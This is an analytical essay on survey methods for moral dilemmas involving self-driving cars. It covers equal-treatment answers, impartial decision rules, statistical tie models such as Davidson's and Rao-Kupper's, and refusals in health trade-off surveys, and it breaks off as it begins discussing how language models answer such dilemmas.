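| Attribute | Forced-choice effect | Most common slider position | Equal treatment in Study 1, then Study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Species | 0.58 | Favouring humans | Not asked |
| Number | 0.51 | Favouring more lives | 39.7%, then 17.9% |
| Age | 0.49 | Favouring the young | 77.3%, then 61.1% |
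| Lawfulness | 0.35 | Favouring legal crossers | Most common answer, then at most 46.9% |
| Social status | 0.35 | Equal | Most common answer, then 84.7% |
| Fitness | 0.16 | Equal | Most common answer, then 88.8% |
| Gender | 0.12 | Equal | 97.9%, then 92.6% |
| Position | 0.10 | Equal | Most common answer in Study 1 |
| Intervention | 0.06 | Equal | Most common answer in Study 1 |

Awad and colleagues read the sliders mostly as support for their original results. The four attributes at the top of the table had strong effects in the forced choices, and their sliders were clearly skewed to the same side. The four at the bottom had weak effects, and users most often set those sliders to equal. This reading is fair, but the slider results for gender and fitness also support Bigman and Gray. Users slightly favored women in the forced choices, but most often chose to treat men and women equally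 when the sliders let them.

Social status is the only attribute for which Awad and colleagues themselves report a clear gap between visitors' choices and their stated preferences. Visitors tended to save people of higher status but most often set the slider to equal treatment. Awad and colleagues suggest that the choices may show an implicit bias against lower-status victims, and that visitors would probably be unhappy if cars acted on it. They present this as an example of why people should be able to state their preferences directly.

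Status and lawfulness have the same forced-choice effect, 0.35, but the sliders went to the middle for status and stayed skewed for lawfulness. If the effect measured what visitors wanted from a car, most could have been expected to want similar rules for both. Part of the gap may come from the comparison behind the number. According to the supplementary information for Awad and colleagues' original paper, the status effect uses only dilemmas that set homeless people against executives, while the slider asks a milder question about social status in general.

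### How far to trust the sliders

The skew for age is hard to interpret because each slider handle started at an estimate of the user's preference instead of in the middle. A user who had saved children throughout and wanted equal treatment had to drag the handle away from the baby to an unlabelled midpoint. If they stopped halfway, they would still be recorded as favouring the young.

Awad and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis for each attribute with only the users who moved that attribute's handle, and they find the same pattern. But this version excludes users who were content with where the handle started, whether in the middle or at one end. The remaining users disagreed with the estimate or wanted to adjust it, and there is no reason to expect them to represent everyone else.

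The starting positions make the result for status more convincing. Visitors had mostly favoured people of higher status, so the handles should usually have started on that side, yet users chose the middle more often than any other position. Any reluctance to contradict their earlier choices would have made them less likely to move the handle there.

The results page at the end of a session is a further complication because it compared visitors' choices with those of other users and showed the estimated preferences on sliders. Awad and colleagues varied whether the survey came before or after this page, so they could check whether seeing it changed people's answers, but their reply combines both groups.

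The users also selected themselves by visiting the website and then agreeing to answer more questions. Anyone who thought it wrong to choose between victims had good reason to leave before reaching the sliders. Their leaving would make support for equal treatment look lower than it is, but it is unknown whether enough people left to matter. Bigman and Gray's Study 1 is better on this point because they set out to match two national populations. But both countries are Western, and they acknowledge that preferences may differ across cultures.

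Awad and colleagues report the most common slider position, which most users may not have chosen. On a continuous scale, the largest cluster could be at the baby's end even if most users chose other positions. The slider results therefore can't be compared directly with the 61.1% who chose equal treatment for age in Study 2, even before considering who the users were.

In both sides' data, people tend to ask for equal treatment on gender, fitness and status once they can, but not on saving more lives. Among the personal features, the two sides disagree only on age. The wording of the third option also seems to matter most for age. When Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman later replaced "equally" with specific rules, such as staying on course, only 41% chose the impartial answer for age.

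## What treating victims equally means when one of them must die

Almost everyone in Bigman and Gray's first study wanted self-driving cars to treat men and women equally. A programmer could not act on that answer alone, because a car with failed brakes still has to hit either the man or the woman. Some supporters of equal treatment might want the car to choose at random, while others might want it to keep going straight regardless of who is in front of it.

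Paulo and colleagues argue that both of these people want impartiality and disagree only about which decision rule should go with it.

### Impartiality without a decision rule

Paulo and colleagues take their idea of impartiality from the philosopher Bernard Gert, who defined it in purely negative terms in *Moral Impartiality* (1995). A choice is impartial if a certain kind of consideration has no influence on it. For a self-driving car, the excluded considerations are the personal features of the potential victims. Programmers who accept this know that they must not choose by gender, but they still need a rule for deciding whom the car should hit, and several quite different rules ignore gender.

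"Equality" can mean more than this, such as equal outcomes or an equal chance of survival. A car that stays on course gives the woman neither, since she dies only because she was in its path. The decision is still impartial, because the car would have done the same if the man had been there.

A broader notion of impartiality allows morally relevant differences to count. Someone could then call it impartial to save a doctor before a criminal, because the doctor does more for society. Paulo and colleagues avoid this version because people would first have to agree on which differences are morally relevant, and that is much of what the surveys are meant to find out.

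### Four rules in two accidents

The table applies four impartial rules to the woman-or-man case and to a case with one person on one side and three on the other.

| Decision rule | Woman in the path, man to the side | Three people in the path, one to the side |
|---|---|---|
| Draw lots | Each has a 50% chance | Each of the four has a 50% chance |
| Stay on course | The woman dies | The three die |
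| Alternate between staying and swerving | The woman dies if the last car swerved, otherwise the man | The three die if the last car swerved, otherwise the one |
| Save the greater number | No answer | The one dies |

If the lone person were in the path instead, staying on course and saving the greater number would both kill that person. If each group is equally likely to be in the path, drawing lots, staying on course and alternating would each kill an average of two people per accident over many accidents, while saving the greater number would kill one.

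The chances of survival also depend on when one calculates them. At the moment of the crash, a woman in the path of a car that never swerves has no chance. A day earlier, when nobody knew who would be standing where, her chance may have been as good as the man's, but only if both were equally likely to end up in a car's path. If elderly people cross the road more slowly and are therefore in a car's path more often, cars that never swerve will kill more of them, even though no programmer considered age.

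Some accidents call for two rules, saving the greater number and choosing at random. In an example from Paulo and colleagues, a car is about to hit a mother and her child. It can swerve left and kill only the child, swerve right and kill only the mother, or stay on course and kill both. Saving the greater number means swerving, but doesn't settle which way. A random choice among all three options would give the mother and the child each a two-in-three chance of dying, because each dies in two of the three outcomes. Ruling out staying on course and then choosing at random between left and right lowers that risk to one in two.

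### Which rules people accept

In November 2023, Paulo and colleagues recruited 102 people through Prolific and asked each of them nine questions. The questions covered three dilemmas, which set a child against an elderly person, a doctor against a homeless person, and a man against a woman. Each dilemma came in three versions that differed only in the third answer. The first two answers each named a victim, and the third was to stay on course, choose at random or alternate, depending on the version. No version offered saving the greater number as an answer.

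| Answers counted | Share choosing the impartial option |
|---|---|
| All nine questions | 68.08% |
| Rule: staying on course | 76.14% |
| Rule: random choice | 66.99% |
| Rule: alternation | 61.11% |
| Dilemma: gender | 89.54% |
| Dilemma: social status | 73.53% |
| Dilemma: age | 41.17% |

Each question offered only one of the rules, so the percentages show how often people accepted a rule rather than pick a victim, not how they chose between rules. With 306 answers per rule, people accepted staying on course 46 more times than alternation. So at least 46 times, someone who accepted staying on course in a dilemma rejected alternation in the same dilemma and named a victim instead. These people evidently did not treat impartiality as an absolute requirement, since they gave it up when they disliked the rule on offer.

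Some respondents may have had a good reason to dislike alternation. The rule that Paulo and colleagues discuss alternates between staying on course and swerving, which a car can do without knowing who is on the road. In the survey's question about the doctor and the homeless person, the rule alternates between the two victims, so the car would have to recognise a homeless person and keep a record of who died last time. Neither group does better in the long run, but status helps to determine who dies in each accident, which Gert's definition excludes.

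The sample is small, and the 918 answers are not independent, because each person gave nine. A cautious margin of error for age, based on 102 people, is about ten percentage points either way. The true figure could therefore be just above 50%, so the study can't establish that most people reject impartiality on age. The order of the three dilemmas is more certain, because the gaps are wide and the same people answered all the questions. Staying on course also did significantly better than either of the other rules. Paulo and colleagues report no test of the six-point difference between random choice and alternation.

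They also report a significant preference for impartiality across all rules and dilemmas, but the statistic they cite is the intercept of a regression whose baseline is staying on course in the gender dilemma. It therefore describes only the best-supported rule in the best-supported dilemma. The overall figure of 68.08% is still well above half, but it is an average over three dilemmas that the researchers picked, and replacing the gender dilemma with another one like the age dilemma would have lowered it considerably.

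### Why support drops so far for age

In Bigman and Gray's studies, 77.3% and then 61.1% of participants chose equal treatment for age, compared with 41.17% here. Sampling error is unlikely to explain the difference, since even the upper end of a cautious margin of error is about ten points below 61.1%. But the participants here came from a different panel than those in the second study and answered four years later.

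Paulo and colleagues suggest that the wording is responsible. Someone who likes the idea of equal treatment may not like any of the specific rules that replaced it in their survey.

This is probably part of the answer, but the gender dilemma came with the same three rules, and support there stayed close to the 92.6% that Bigman and Gray found in their second study. A rule's unattractiveness seems to matter most when the alternative is tempting. Someone who dislikes leaving a death to chance may still accept it between a man and a woman, because saving someone for being a woman seems worse to them. They may reject it between a child and an elderly person, because they can save the child without feeling that they have done wrong.

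The published regression coefficients imply that changing the rule from staying on course to alternating would reduce a typical participant's chance of choosing impartiality from 99% to 96% for gender, but from 56% to 20% for age. These figures only illustrate the explanation, because the regression assumes that changing the rule multiplies the odds by the same factor in every dilemma, which Paulo and colleagues did not test.

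The 41.17% is therefore better read as the share of answers in which impartiality, combined with one of these rules, was more appealing than saving the child. A more appealing rule could raise that share.

### Do people like chance, or only impartiality?

In *Deliberately Prejudiced Self-Driving Vehicles Elicit the Most Outrage* (2021), Julian De Freitas and Mina Cikara found that people were more outraged by cars that deliberately killed a member of a particular group than by cars that killed indiscriminately. This was true even when the deliberate victim came from a group they favoured less, such as an elderly person, and the indiscriminate victim was a child. De Freitas and Cikara conclude that people prefer random choice to the options in forced-choice surveys.

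Paulo and colleagues think instead that people are less angry about a random killing because it is impartial, and that randomness itself has no special appeal. An experiment that compares only a random car with a prejudiced one can't tell these explanations apart, because the random car is also the only impartial one. If people valued chance for its own sake, random choice should have beaten staying on course in Paulo and colleagues' own survey, but it came nine points behind.

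Staying on course still has some appeal, because many people judge harm from an action more severely than the same harm from inaction. Lab Manager's *To Crash or Swerve?* describes research by Meder and colleagues, which found that people generally preferred to stay in the lane, even when this did not minimise the expected harm. The rule is also easy for a car to follow, since it requires no information about who or what is in the other lane.

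### Drawing lots between one person and two

The main experiments in *Autonomous systems in ethical dilemmas* (Bodenschatz, Uhl and Walkowitz, 2021) give no personal features of the potential victims. Participants choose between harming one anonymous person, harming two, or leaving the decision to a 50:50 draw. Saving the greater number and drawing lots are both impartial here, so the experiments measure how people split between these two decision rules.

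The first study used money instead of lives. Students at a German university did a tedious task and earned an average of €8.70. The researchers then put them in groups of four, in which one member, the decider, had to cancel either one person's earnings or those of two others. For 50 deciders the loss was real, and another 150 students waited in the laboratory to learn whether they would be paid. A further 52 deciders made the same choice knowing that everyone would keep their money.

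| Situation | Harm the one | Draw lots | Harm the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earnings, hypothetical loss (52 people) | 55.8% | 34.6% | 9.6% |
| Earnings, real loss (50 people) | 48% | 46% | 6% |
| Self-driving car, lives (389 people) | 67.6% | 30.6% | 1.8% |

Bodenschatz and colleagues conclude that drawing lots is especially appealing when the consequences are real, but with about fifty people in each group, the 11-point difference could easily be due to chance. The last row comes from an online survey of Americans and is the closest of the three to the trolley-style surveys. Nearly a third of these respondents would give two pedestrians no better chance than one.

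A second group of 372 Americans answered a question about hospital patients that included personal features. An algorithm could send the only available specialist to a 50-year-old with a 75% chance of survival or a 59-year-old with an 85% chance. Of the respondents, 51.1% preferred to draw lots, 32.0% chose to let the younger patient die and 16.9% the older one. Bodenschatz and colleagues chose the numbers so that even people who want to do the most good could disagree, because the younger patient may have more years to gain while the older one is more likely to live. Some respondents may have preferred lots because they thought age should not count, and others because they couldn't work out which patient to save.

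### Should three people get a better chance than one?

Anyone who ignores personal features can easily accept a coin toss between a man and a woman, but a toss between one person and three is harder. The best-known defence of tossing a coin between groups of unequal size is John Taurek's *Should the Numbers Count?* (1977). Taurek imagines six people who will die without a certain drug. One needs the whole supply, while the other five need a fifth of it each. If he had no special tie to any of them, Taurek would toss a coin, which gives everyone an even chance of survival.

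Taurek argues that deaths don't add up across people. Each of the five would lose one life, their own, as would the sixth person, and nobody would suffer five deaths. Anyone who calls five deaths a worse outcome must say for whom they are worse, and Taurek denies that there is any such person. He would therefore show equal concern for each person by giving each the same chance of surviving.

T. M. Scanlon makes a version of the main objection to tossing a coin in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). With one person on the left and one on the right, a coin toss seems right. But if two more people join the left and the rescuer still tosses a coin, each newcomer can complain that the rescuer would have done the same without them. One could reply for Taurek that each newcomer does count, because each gets the same 50% chance as everybody else, and that they can't demand that their presence also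 improve their neighbours' chances at the expense of the person on the right.

The reply shows that a coin toss is consistent with caring about each person, but the toss still leads to more deaths on average. In the one-or-three case, an average of two people die with a coin toss, while one dies if the rescuer saves the greater number. Jens Timmermann proposes a compromise in *The Individualist Lottery* (2004). Each person gets one ticket, and the rescuer saves the winner and anyone else who can be saved along with them. The three then have a 75% chance of survival and the one has 25%, for an average of 1.5 deaths. A respondent who thinks that numbers should matter but not decide everything might prefer this to a coin toss. Bodenschatz and colleagues offered only the 50:50 draw, so they can't say how many would.

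### Rule 9 of the German ethics code

Rule 9 of the German government ethics commission's 2017 code for automated driving bans any distinction between victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also prohibits offsetting victims against one another, but general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable under the same rule.

The first part of the code is impartiality in Gert's sense. The code requires nothing more in the woman-or-man case, and a car that tosses a coin would comply with the first part just as well as one that never swerves. In the one-or-three case, the two remaining parts conflict, because sacrificing one person to save three looks like offsetting but is also what a program for reducing the number of casualties would do.

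The commission reconciled them by considering the program before any accident has happened. It accepted that programming all cars to minimise casualties could be justified if this reduced the risk to every road user equally, since nobody would yet know who would be sacrificed. But it did not conclude that one person may be sacrificed to save others in an emergency.

Rule 9 also forbids those who create traffic risks from sacrificing people who are not involved. A car that swerves onto the pavement to spare its passengers could break this part of the rule even if it saved more lives, so the rule may forbid swerving in some cases where the surveys allow it.

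### Is equal treatment a way out of the dilemma?

A defender of forced choice could say that the equal-treatment option just lets respondents avoid the question. Dilemmas are useful because they show what people will give up when they can't have everything. Someone who ticks "equally" gives up nothing and doesn't have to imagine either victim dead.

The complaint that people choose equal treatment as a way out of the dilemma is fair when the third answer is vague, but much less so for the answers that Paulo and colleagues used. In their alternation option, respondents read twice that somebody will be killed, and those who choose it accept both deaths in turn. If support for equal treatment had come mostly from people looking for a way out, it should have collapsed once the third answer described an actual policy, but for gender it remained at about nine in ten. The steep fall for age is more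 consistent with the complaint, though it could equally mean that people disliked the rules.

These surveys ask how cars should be programmed, but the complaint also treats the respondent as someone at the scene of an accident who has to save one person or the other. A program applies to every accident of the same kind, so an instruction never to swerve determines who dies in each of them. In a thousand accidents with one person on one side and two on the other, a thousand people would die if cars always saved the greater number, and about 1,500 would die if they drew lots. People who want every car to draw lots are asking for a policy that would kill about 500 more people, so it is hard to say that they are giving up nothing.

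A rule for all cars can also change what happens on the road. A proposal in ERCIM News would have every self-driving car brake hard and never swerve. The proposal acknowledges that this would cause some deaths that a human driver might have prevented. But everyone would know what the cars were going to do, so traffic conditions could be changed to prevent such emergencies. One can reject this trade-off, but accepting or rejecting it means choosing between policies with different victims.

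People could still choose a lottery because it lets them feel less responsible. Bodenschatz and colleagues tried to rule this out in two ways. They told deciders in advance that they would learn whose money the draw had cancelled, so nobody could use the draw to avoid knowing the result. They also asked 72 other students to divide 100 points among three deciders according to how moral each choice was. The decider who drew lots averaged 45.1 points, and the one who harmed the single person averaged 43.6. Half of the students gave their highest score to the decider who drew lots.

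Bodenschatz and colleagues take this as evidence that the deciders were acting on moral considerations. It does show that many people see a lottery as a respectable moral choice. *Do Moral Robots Always Fail?* reports a similar result from an online survey of 330 people, who rated random decisions as the most just, although slightly more of them preferred decisions based on ethical rules. But the students who gave out the points had not made the choices themselves. A decider might have let the computer draw to avoid guilt, and a rater might still have admired the choice as fair.

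## How ties and opt-outs enter a model of choice

Suppose 100 people take a survey that offers equal treatment as a third answer, and 15 save the young, 5 save the old and 80 choose "equal". If a second survey removed that answer, the number saving the young could be anywhere from 15 to 95, even if the 20 who took a side chose the same side again. To predict a single figure, a researcher has to make an assumption about how the other 80 would choose. Statistical models of choice rest on different assumptions, and their predictions for this example range from 55 to 75.

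### Strengths and odds

Most of these models extend one that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It gives each option a positive number, called its strength, and the probability of choosing an option is its share of the two strengths:

$$P(i\text{ over }j)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j}$$

If saving the young has a strength of 3 and saving the old has a strength of 1, the model predicts that people save the young three times out of four. Only the ratio matters, so strengths of 30 and 10 give the same prediction. Researchers can build a strength out of attributes, with one weight for age, another for gender and so on. These weights describe changes in odds, whereas the AMCE describes a change in probability.

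The two probabilities add up to 1, so a tie has zero probability. Analysts often handle ties with a rule of thumb. *A Statistical Framework for Ranking LLM-Based Chatbots* (2024) describes an earlier ranking that counted each tie between two chatbots as half a win for each. *A Bayesian Bradley-Terry model to compare multiple ML algorithms* (2022) lists two other rules: counting a tie as a full win for both sides, or leaving it out.

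These rules may do little harm in a league table, but in a moral survey they depend on assumptions about people. Researchers who count equal-treatment answers as half-votes assume that the people who gave them would split evenly if they had to choose, while researchers who leave those answers out assume that these people would split in the same way as everyone else.

### Two models with a third answer

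Rao and Kupper (1967) treat a tie as a failure to see enough of a difference. Each respondent perceives the difference between the options with some random error, and calls it a tie if the perceived difference is below a threshold. With $\theta\ge 1$ setting the threshold, the probabilities are

$$P(i)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\theta\pi_j},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{(\theta^2-1)\,\pi_i\pi_j}{(\pi_i+\theta\pi_j)(\theta\pi_i+\pi_j)}$$

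Davidson (1970) instead gives the tie a strength of its own, proportional to the geometric mean of the other two:

$$P(i)=\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}},\qquad P(\text{tie})=\frac{\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}{\pi_i+\pi_j+\nu\sqrt{\pi_i\pi_j}}$$

The tie parameter $\nu$ measures how ready people are to call a tie. Both models reduce to Bradley and Terry's when ties are impossible ($\theta=1$ or $\nu=0$).

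In the invented survey, three times as many people save the young as save the old, so Davidson's strength ratio is 3 and the strengths can be set to 3 and 1. "Equal" is 16 times as common as saving the old, so $\nu\sqrt{3}=16$ and $\nu$ is about 9.2. The three terms in the denominator are then 3, 1 and 16, or 15%, 5% and 80% of the total. Setting $\nu$ to zero removes the "equal" answer, and the predicted split becomes 75% for saving the young and 25% for saving the old.

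Rao and Kupper's model also fits the three percentages exactly, with a strength ratio of about 1.8 and a threshold parameter $\theta$ of about 10.4. But it predicts a 65 to 35 split without the third answer. In this model, most of the 80 perceive a difference too small to reach the threshold. When they have to choose, they act on that difference, which favors the young somewhat more often than the old.

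| Treatment of the 80 "equal" answers | How the 80 would split | Forced-choice prediction | Resulting age effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson's model, or leaving them out | 60 to 20 | 75 to 25 | 0.50 |
| Rao and Kupper's model | About 50 to 30 | About 65 to 35 | 0.29 |
| Half a vote to each side | 40 to 40 | 55 to 45 | 0.10 |

The 100 answers can't show which tie model is right, because both fit them perfectly. Even if Davidson's model were known to be correct, its predicted 75% would have a margin of error of about 19 percentage points, because only 20 people took a side.

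### Testing proportionality

Davidson's prediction depends on proportionality, the assumption that removing one answer leaves the ratio between the others unchanged. The psychologist R. Duncan Luce had proposed this as an axiom of choice, and Davidson built his model to satisfy it. Rao and Kupper's model violates it, as *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (2024) points out. In the invented survey, proportionality requires supporters of equal treatment to save the young three times as often as the old when forced to choose. They might favor the young more or less strongly than that.

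A researcher can test the assumption by running a survey with and without an "equal" option, dropping the "equal" answers from the three-answer version, and checking whether the remaining answers split the same way as in the forced-choice version. Bigman and Gray's first study reports the percentages needed for this check for age and for the number of victims.

*Indecision Modeling* (McElfresh, Chan and colleagues, 2020) reports a pilot study that asked people which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in age, drinking habits and number of dependent children, and everyone answered the same 15 questions. One group of 62 people could also answer "flip a coin", while a second group of 60 could not. When the coin was available, 581 answers went to the more popular patient in each pair, 74 to the less popular one and 275 to the coin. Without it, 751 went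 to the more popular patient and 149 to the less popular one.

The table sets the predictions from the three-answer groups beside what the forced groups actually did. The percentages are for the favoured side.

| Question | Davidson, or leaving ties out | Rao and Kupper | Half-votes | Forced group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Children or elderly people (Bigman and Gray) | 98% | 88% | 61% | 96% |
| More or fewer lives (Bigman and Gray) | 99.5% | 96% | 80% | 99.6% |
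| Kidney patients (McElfresh and colleagues) | 89% | 82–83% | 77% | 83% |

Half-votes do worst in every row. Proportionality does very well for the cars, where the gap for age is within sampling error, but this is an easy test because almost everyone who took a side took the same one. Only about six people in the three-answer group wanted to save the elderly.

For the kidney patients, proportionality overpredicts the favoured side's share by five points. McElfresh and colleagues reject both proportionality and half-votes at the 1% level. Their test treats all answers as independent, although each person gave 15, so the evidence is probably weaker than the 1% level implies.

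The pilot doesn't quite support their other conclusion, that people flip coins even when two patients don't seem about equally deserving. It shows that coin-flippers would not split evenly if they had to choose, but people who see two patients as nearly equal may still lean slightly towards one. Rao and Kupper's model describes such people, and its average prediction over the 15 questions is within about a point of the forced group's result. It does less well on some individual questions. For one pair, 35 of the 62 people offered a coin flipped it, and the model predicts that about 71% of people would choose the favoured patient if forced, but 54 of the 60 people who weren't offered a coin (90%) chose that patient.

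Neither tie model works in both studies, so a researcher who wants to know what people do under forced choice should include a forced group instead of relying on a formula.

Even an accurate prediction covers only which answer people would click. Suppose an analyst fitted Davidson's model to Bigman and Gray's question about age and published only the strengths. The analyst would report that the young outweigh the old by 44 to 1, although 77% of respondents had asked for equal treatment, so the analyst has to publish the tie parameter too.

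### People who take the opt-out

Consumer research gives another reason to doubt proportionality. In *The Effect of Forced Choice on Choice* (2003), Ravi Dhar and Itamar Simonson compared product choices with and without the option to buy nothing. That option took a disproportionate share from products that were average on every attribute. Unsure buyers who are forced to choose find an average product attractive because it is easy to defend, but they have less use for it when they can decline to choose.

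Something similar could happen with the cars. If unsure people choose to stay on course when they have to answer, an opt-out would take more answers from "stay" than from "swerve", and the estimated effect of intervention would change even though nobody had changed their mind about swerving. The analogy is limited because a shopper can put off buying, but the car has to hit someone.

People may also take an opt-out to save effort. Jon Krosnick and colleagues examined nine experiments from three household surveys in *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (2002). People chose "no opinion" more often when they had less education, put little effort into answering, or were answering questions late in the survey. Answers were no less consistent over time when the option was left out. The researchers conclude that offering it may prevent surveys from measuring real opinions.

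On this view, some of the 80 people in the invented survey do favour the young and said "equal" because it was easier. Their forced answers would then be a better measure of what they think. The strong preferences in Bigman and Gray's data when people had to break a tie fit this explanation as well as they fit a principled objection combined with an underlying preference.

Low effort is a less plausible explanation for the gender result, since Bigman and Gray excluded people who failed attention checks and 97.9% of the rest still chose equal treatment. "Treat them equally" is also a view about what cars should do, unlike "no opinion". Low effort is a greater concern in surveys whose third answer is vague or combines several meanings, such as "it depends or I can't decide".

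### Why people flip a coin

In both tie models, ties are more likely when the options are closer. *Which factors should be included in triage?*, a British survey of 763 people, found this pattern in choices about which of two patients should get treatment in a pandemic. When the gap in survival chances was wide, a large majority chose the patient with the better chance. As the gap narrowed, more people chose to give both patients an equal chance of treatment, and about half did when the survival chances were 49% and 51%.

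Closeness doesn't fully explain how often people choose equal treatment, though. Davidson's model uses the same $\nu$ for every pair, but Bigman and Gray's percentages imply a $\nu$ of roughly 23 for age and 9 for the number of victims. If $\nu$ were 9 for age too, about 58% of people would choose equal treatment under the model, whereas 77% actually did. These estimates are rough because so few people took the unpopular side. But the difference is what one would expect if some people object to using age as a reason, however strongly they lean towards the child.

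Researchers can allow for such objections by fitting a separate $\nu$ to each attribute. *Interpretable Feature Discovery from Unstructured Data Using LLMs and Statistical Choice Models* (2026) uses this approach as its classical baseline. The higher $\nu$ for age shows that people call more ties about it, but not why they do.

McElfresh and colleagues tried to find out why in a larger study. They showed each of 132 people 40 random pairs of kidney patients, with the coin available, and excluded 26 people who never used it. They then fitted several models to each remaining person's answers. Five of the models represent different reasons for indecision.

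| Reason for flipping the coin | When the person flips | People for whom this model fitted best (of 106) |
|---|---|---|
| The patients are too similar | Their values differ by less than a threshold | 29 |
| The patients are too different | Their values differ by more than a threshold | 11 |
| Both are poor candidates | Both values fall below a threshold | 8 |
| Both are good candidates | Both values exceed a threshold | 22 |
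| Each has something in their favour | Neither is clearly better on every feature | 0 |

The first is Davidson's model in different notation, with $\nu=e^{\lambda}$ for a threshold $\lambda$. It fitted more people than any other model of indecision, but only about a quarter of them. For 35 of the 106 people, a neural network or a standard choice model did better than all five models of indecision. The neural network was the best model for 30 people, but for the typical participant it predicted new answers slightly worse than guessing.

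McElfresh and colleagues take the mixture as evidence that people have different reasons for indecision. That is plausible, but the models performed similarly. For the typical participant, the five models gave new answers an average probability of between 39% and 44%, compared with 33% for guessing among three answers. Twenty answers per person for fitting and twenty for testing are not enough to say with confidence why any one person flipped the coin. The second model is also an implausible description of anyone's reasoning, because it has people flip a coin when one patient is clearly better.

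The same paper has an example that is easier to interpret, in which two patients are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other four. When people had to choose, they overwhelmingly gave the kidney to the patient who drank less, but most preferred a coin flip when that was an option. Bigman and Gray found the same pattern for gender.

Changing an answer when a question is repeated is another sign of indecision. In *On the Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler et al., 2024), participants answered questions about the same kidney patients in ten sessions over two weeks. They changed their answers to controversial cases around 10 to 18% of the time, and were more likely to do so when they took longer or found the decision harder.

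### Indifference and conflict

A respondent can find a choice hard because neither option matters to them or because both matter a lot. The models above reduce the comparison to a single difference in strength or a single tie parameter, so they can't distinguish these cases. Flanigan and Si (2026), in *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons*, keep the reasons on each side separate.

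They assume that a person has several priorities, such as saving more people and protecting family. Let $s^+$ be the total weight of the priorities that favour one option and $s^-$ the total weight of those that favour the other. Then

$$r=s^+ + s^-,\qquad \kappa=s^+ - s^-$$

where $r$ measures how much is at stake for the person and $\kappa$ how far the balance tips. The person is indifferent if $r$ is below a threshold $\tau_r$. If $r$ is high enough but $|\kappa|$ is less than a set fraction $\tau_\kappa$ of it, the person is in conflict. Otherwise they have a preference.

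Flanigan and Si give one example in which a trolley will hit either a plastic bag or an old sandwich, and another in which it will kill either the respondent's mother or 1,000 strangers. With invented scores of 0.04 and 0.01 for the options in the first choice, and 0.45 and 0.42 in the second, the difference is $\kappa=0.03$ in both, so a model that uses only the difference would treat the two choices alike. But $r$ is 0.05 in the first and 0.87 in the second. With thresholds of, say, $\tau_r=0.2$ and $\tau_\kappa=0.1$, the first choice counts as indifference and the second as conflict.

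Whether a person is indifferent or conflicted matters for what a car should do. An indifferent person would presumably accept either outcome, so a programmer could break the tie by any convenient rule. But a conflicted person may strongly object to one way of breaking it, such as by the victims' ages.

Flanigan and Si also identify a problem that a third answer doesn't solve. Equal treatment can be a property of a whole policy, such as saving men and women equally often. For someone who wants this, whether the car should save the woman in one accident depends on whom it saves in others, and a question about a single accident leaves that out. Flanigan and Si prove that some priorities of this kind can't be detected from answers to separate pairs, however many pairs a researcher collects. Alternation, which Paulo and colleagues offered as an answer, can only be expressed when the question is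 about a policy.

Their other results come from simulated respondents. When these respondents had to choose and resolved their indecision in ways that didn't match the learning program's assumptions, the program learned their preferences less accurately, much less so on some measures and modestly less on others. Letting them report indecision greatly reduced the number of questions the program needed, even if they couldn't say whether it was indifference or conflict. Simulations can't show whether real people would report these states reliably.

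### Refusals in health surveys

Health economists met the same difficulty long before surveys about self-driving cars. In a person trade-off, they ask how many patients with one condition a programme would have to cure to do as much good as curing 100 patients with another. The answer, known as the indifference point, is supposed to show how much worse one condition is than the other. But many people refuse to trade. Some say that curing 100 patients always does as much good as curing any other 100, whatever their conditions. Others say that no number would be enough.

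Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues (2005), in *Trading people versus trading time*, interviewed people while they answered. One group of 22 compared saving healthy people with saving people who had paraplegia, and 91% valued the two equally. Earlier in the interview, the same participants had said how many years of life they thought someone should give up to avoid paraplegia. Only 25% of those earlier answers implied equal value.

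Their comments help explain the gap. In the question about years of life, many imagined having paraplegia themselves. In the question about saving patients, 59% mentioned that the lives were of equal value, and one woman worried that picking a group would make her prejudiced. These people could see a difference between the two conditions and still reject it as a reason for deciding who lives. For others, "equal" meant something less definite, as when one participant explained, "I couldn't decide to save one or the other".

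Damschroder and colleagues handled refusals in three ways. They excluded two people who protested against the questions, one of whom compared them to asking which child you love more. Two others would not choose which group to treat when comparing leg pain with shortness of breath, and the researchers interpreted this as valuing both cures equally. They recorded people who would never trade as having an infinite indifference point, and reported medians, which a few infinite answers barely affect. A similar reluctance to choose could therefore count as missing data or as a preference for equality, depending on how the participant expressed it.

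Leaving out people who won't trade can also make a preference look more common than it is. *Who should receive treatment?*, a survey about health care priorities, reports that 94.3% preferred treating children over the elderly. That percentage covers only the 123 respondents (47.1%) who were willing to trade. Those who were willing to trade and preferred children make up about 44% of all respondents.

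Some researchers reduce unwanted answers during the survey. In *Eliciting Distributive Preferences in Health Care Resource Allocation*, respondents chose between giving 100 people a shorter or a longer extension of life. If they made the "unexpected" choice, the questioning paused and they could reconsider or leave. This catches mistakes but also puts pressure on anyone with a reason to prefer the smaller gain. By contrast, *Who Shall Not Be Treated*, a study of attitudes in 28 countries, asks which of two equally sick patients should have heart surgery first and treats favouring neither as a substantive view, a rejection of priority based on personal features.

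Damschroder, Zikmund-Fisher and colleagues (2004), in *REFUSALS TO MAKE TRADE-OFFS*, suspected that people refused because they resented having to ration care. They randomly assigned 1,754 people either to decide which of two treatments to fund or only to judge which group of patients had benefited more. People who only had to judge were less outraged, as expected, but their odds of refusing to make a trade-off were nearly six times higher. Refusal was also more common among people who were less comfortable with numbers and among those who found the survey easy, so principle is unlikely to explain every refusal.

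A later paper on two trials with 2,400 people, *Why People Refuse to Make Tradeoffs in Person Tradeoff Elicitations* (Damschroder, Roberts and colleagues, 2007), recommends putting respondents in the position of a decision-maker, because people refused less often when they were under more pressure to decide. This produces more usable numbers, but the pressure may have made some people think harder about the trade-off and others give a number they didn't believe in. The refusal rate can't distinguish between these effects, because both lower it.

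## How language models answer when only two answers are allowed

Most studies that put the Moral Machine's dilemmas to language models accept only two answers, as the website did. Researchers compute the same nine effects for the model as for the website's visitors and measure the distance between the two sets. They treat a short distance as evidence that the model's moral judgement resembles people's, but this evidence is weaker than it looks. A model can get closer to the visitors by answering at random more often, and ignoring features that most people want ignored can move it further away.

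### The standard procedure

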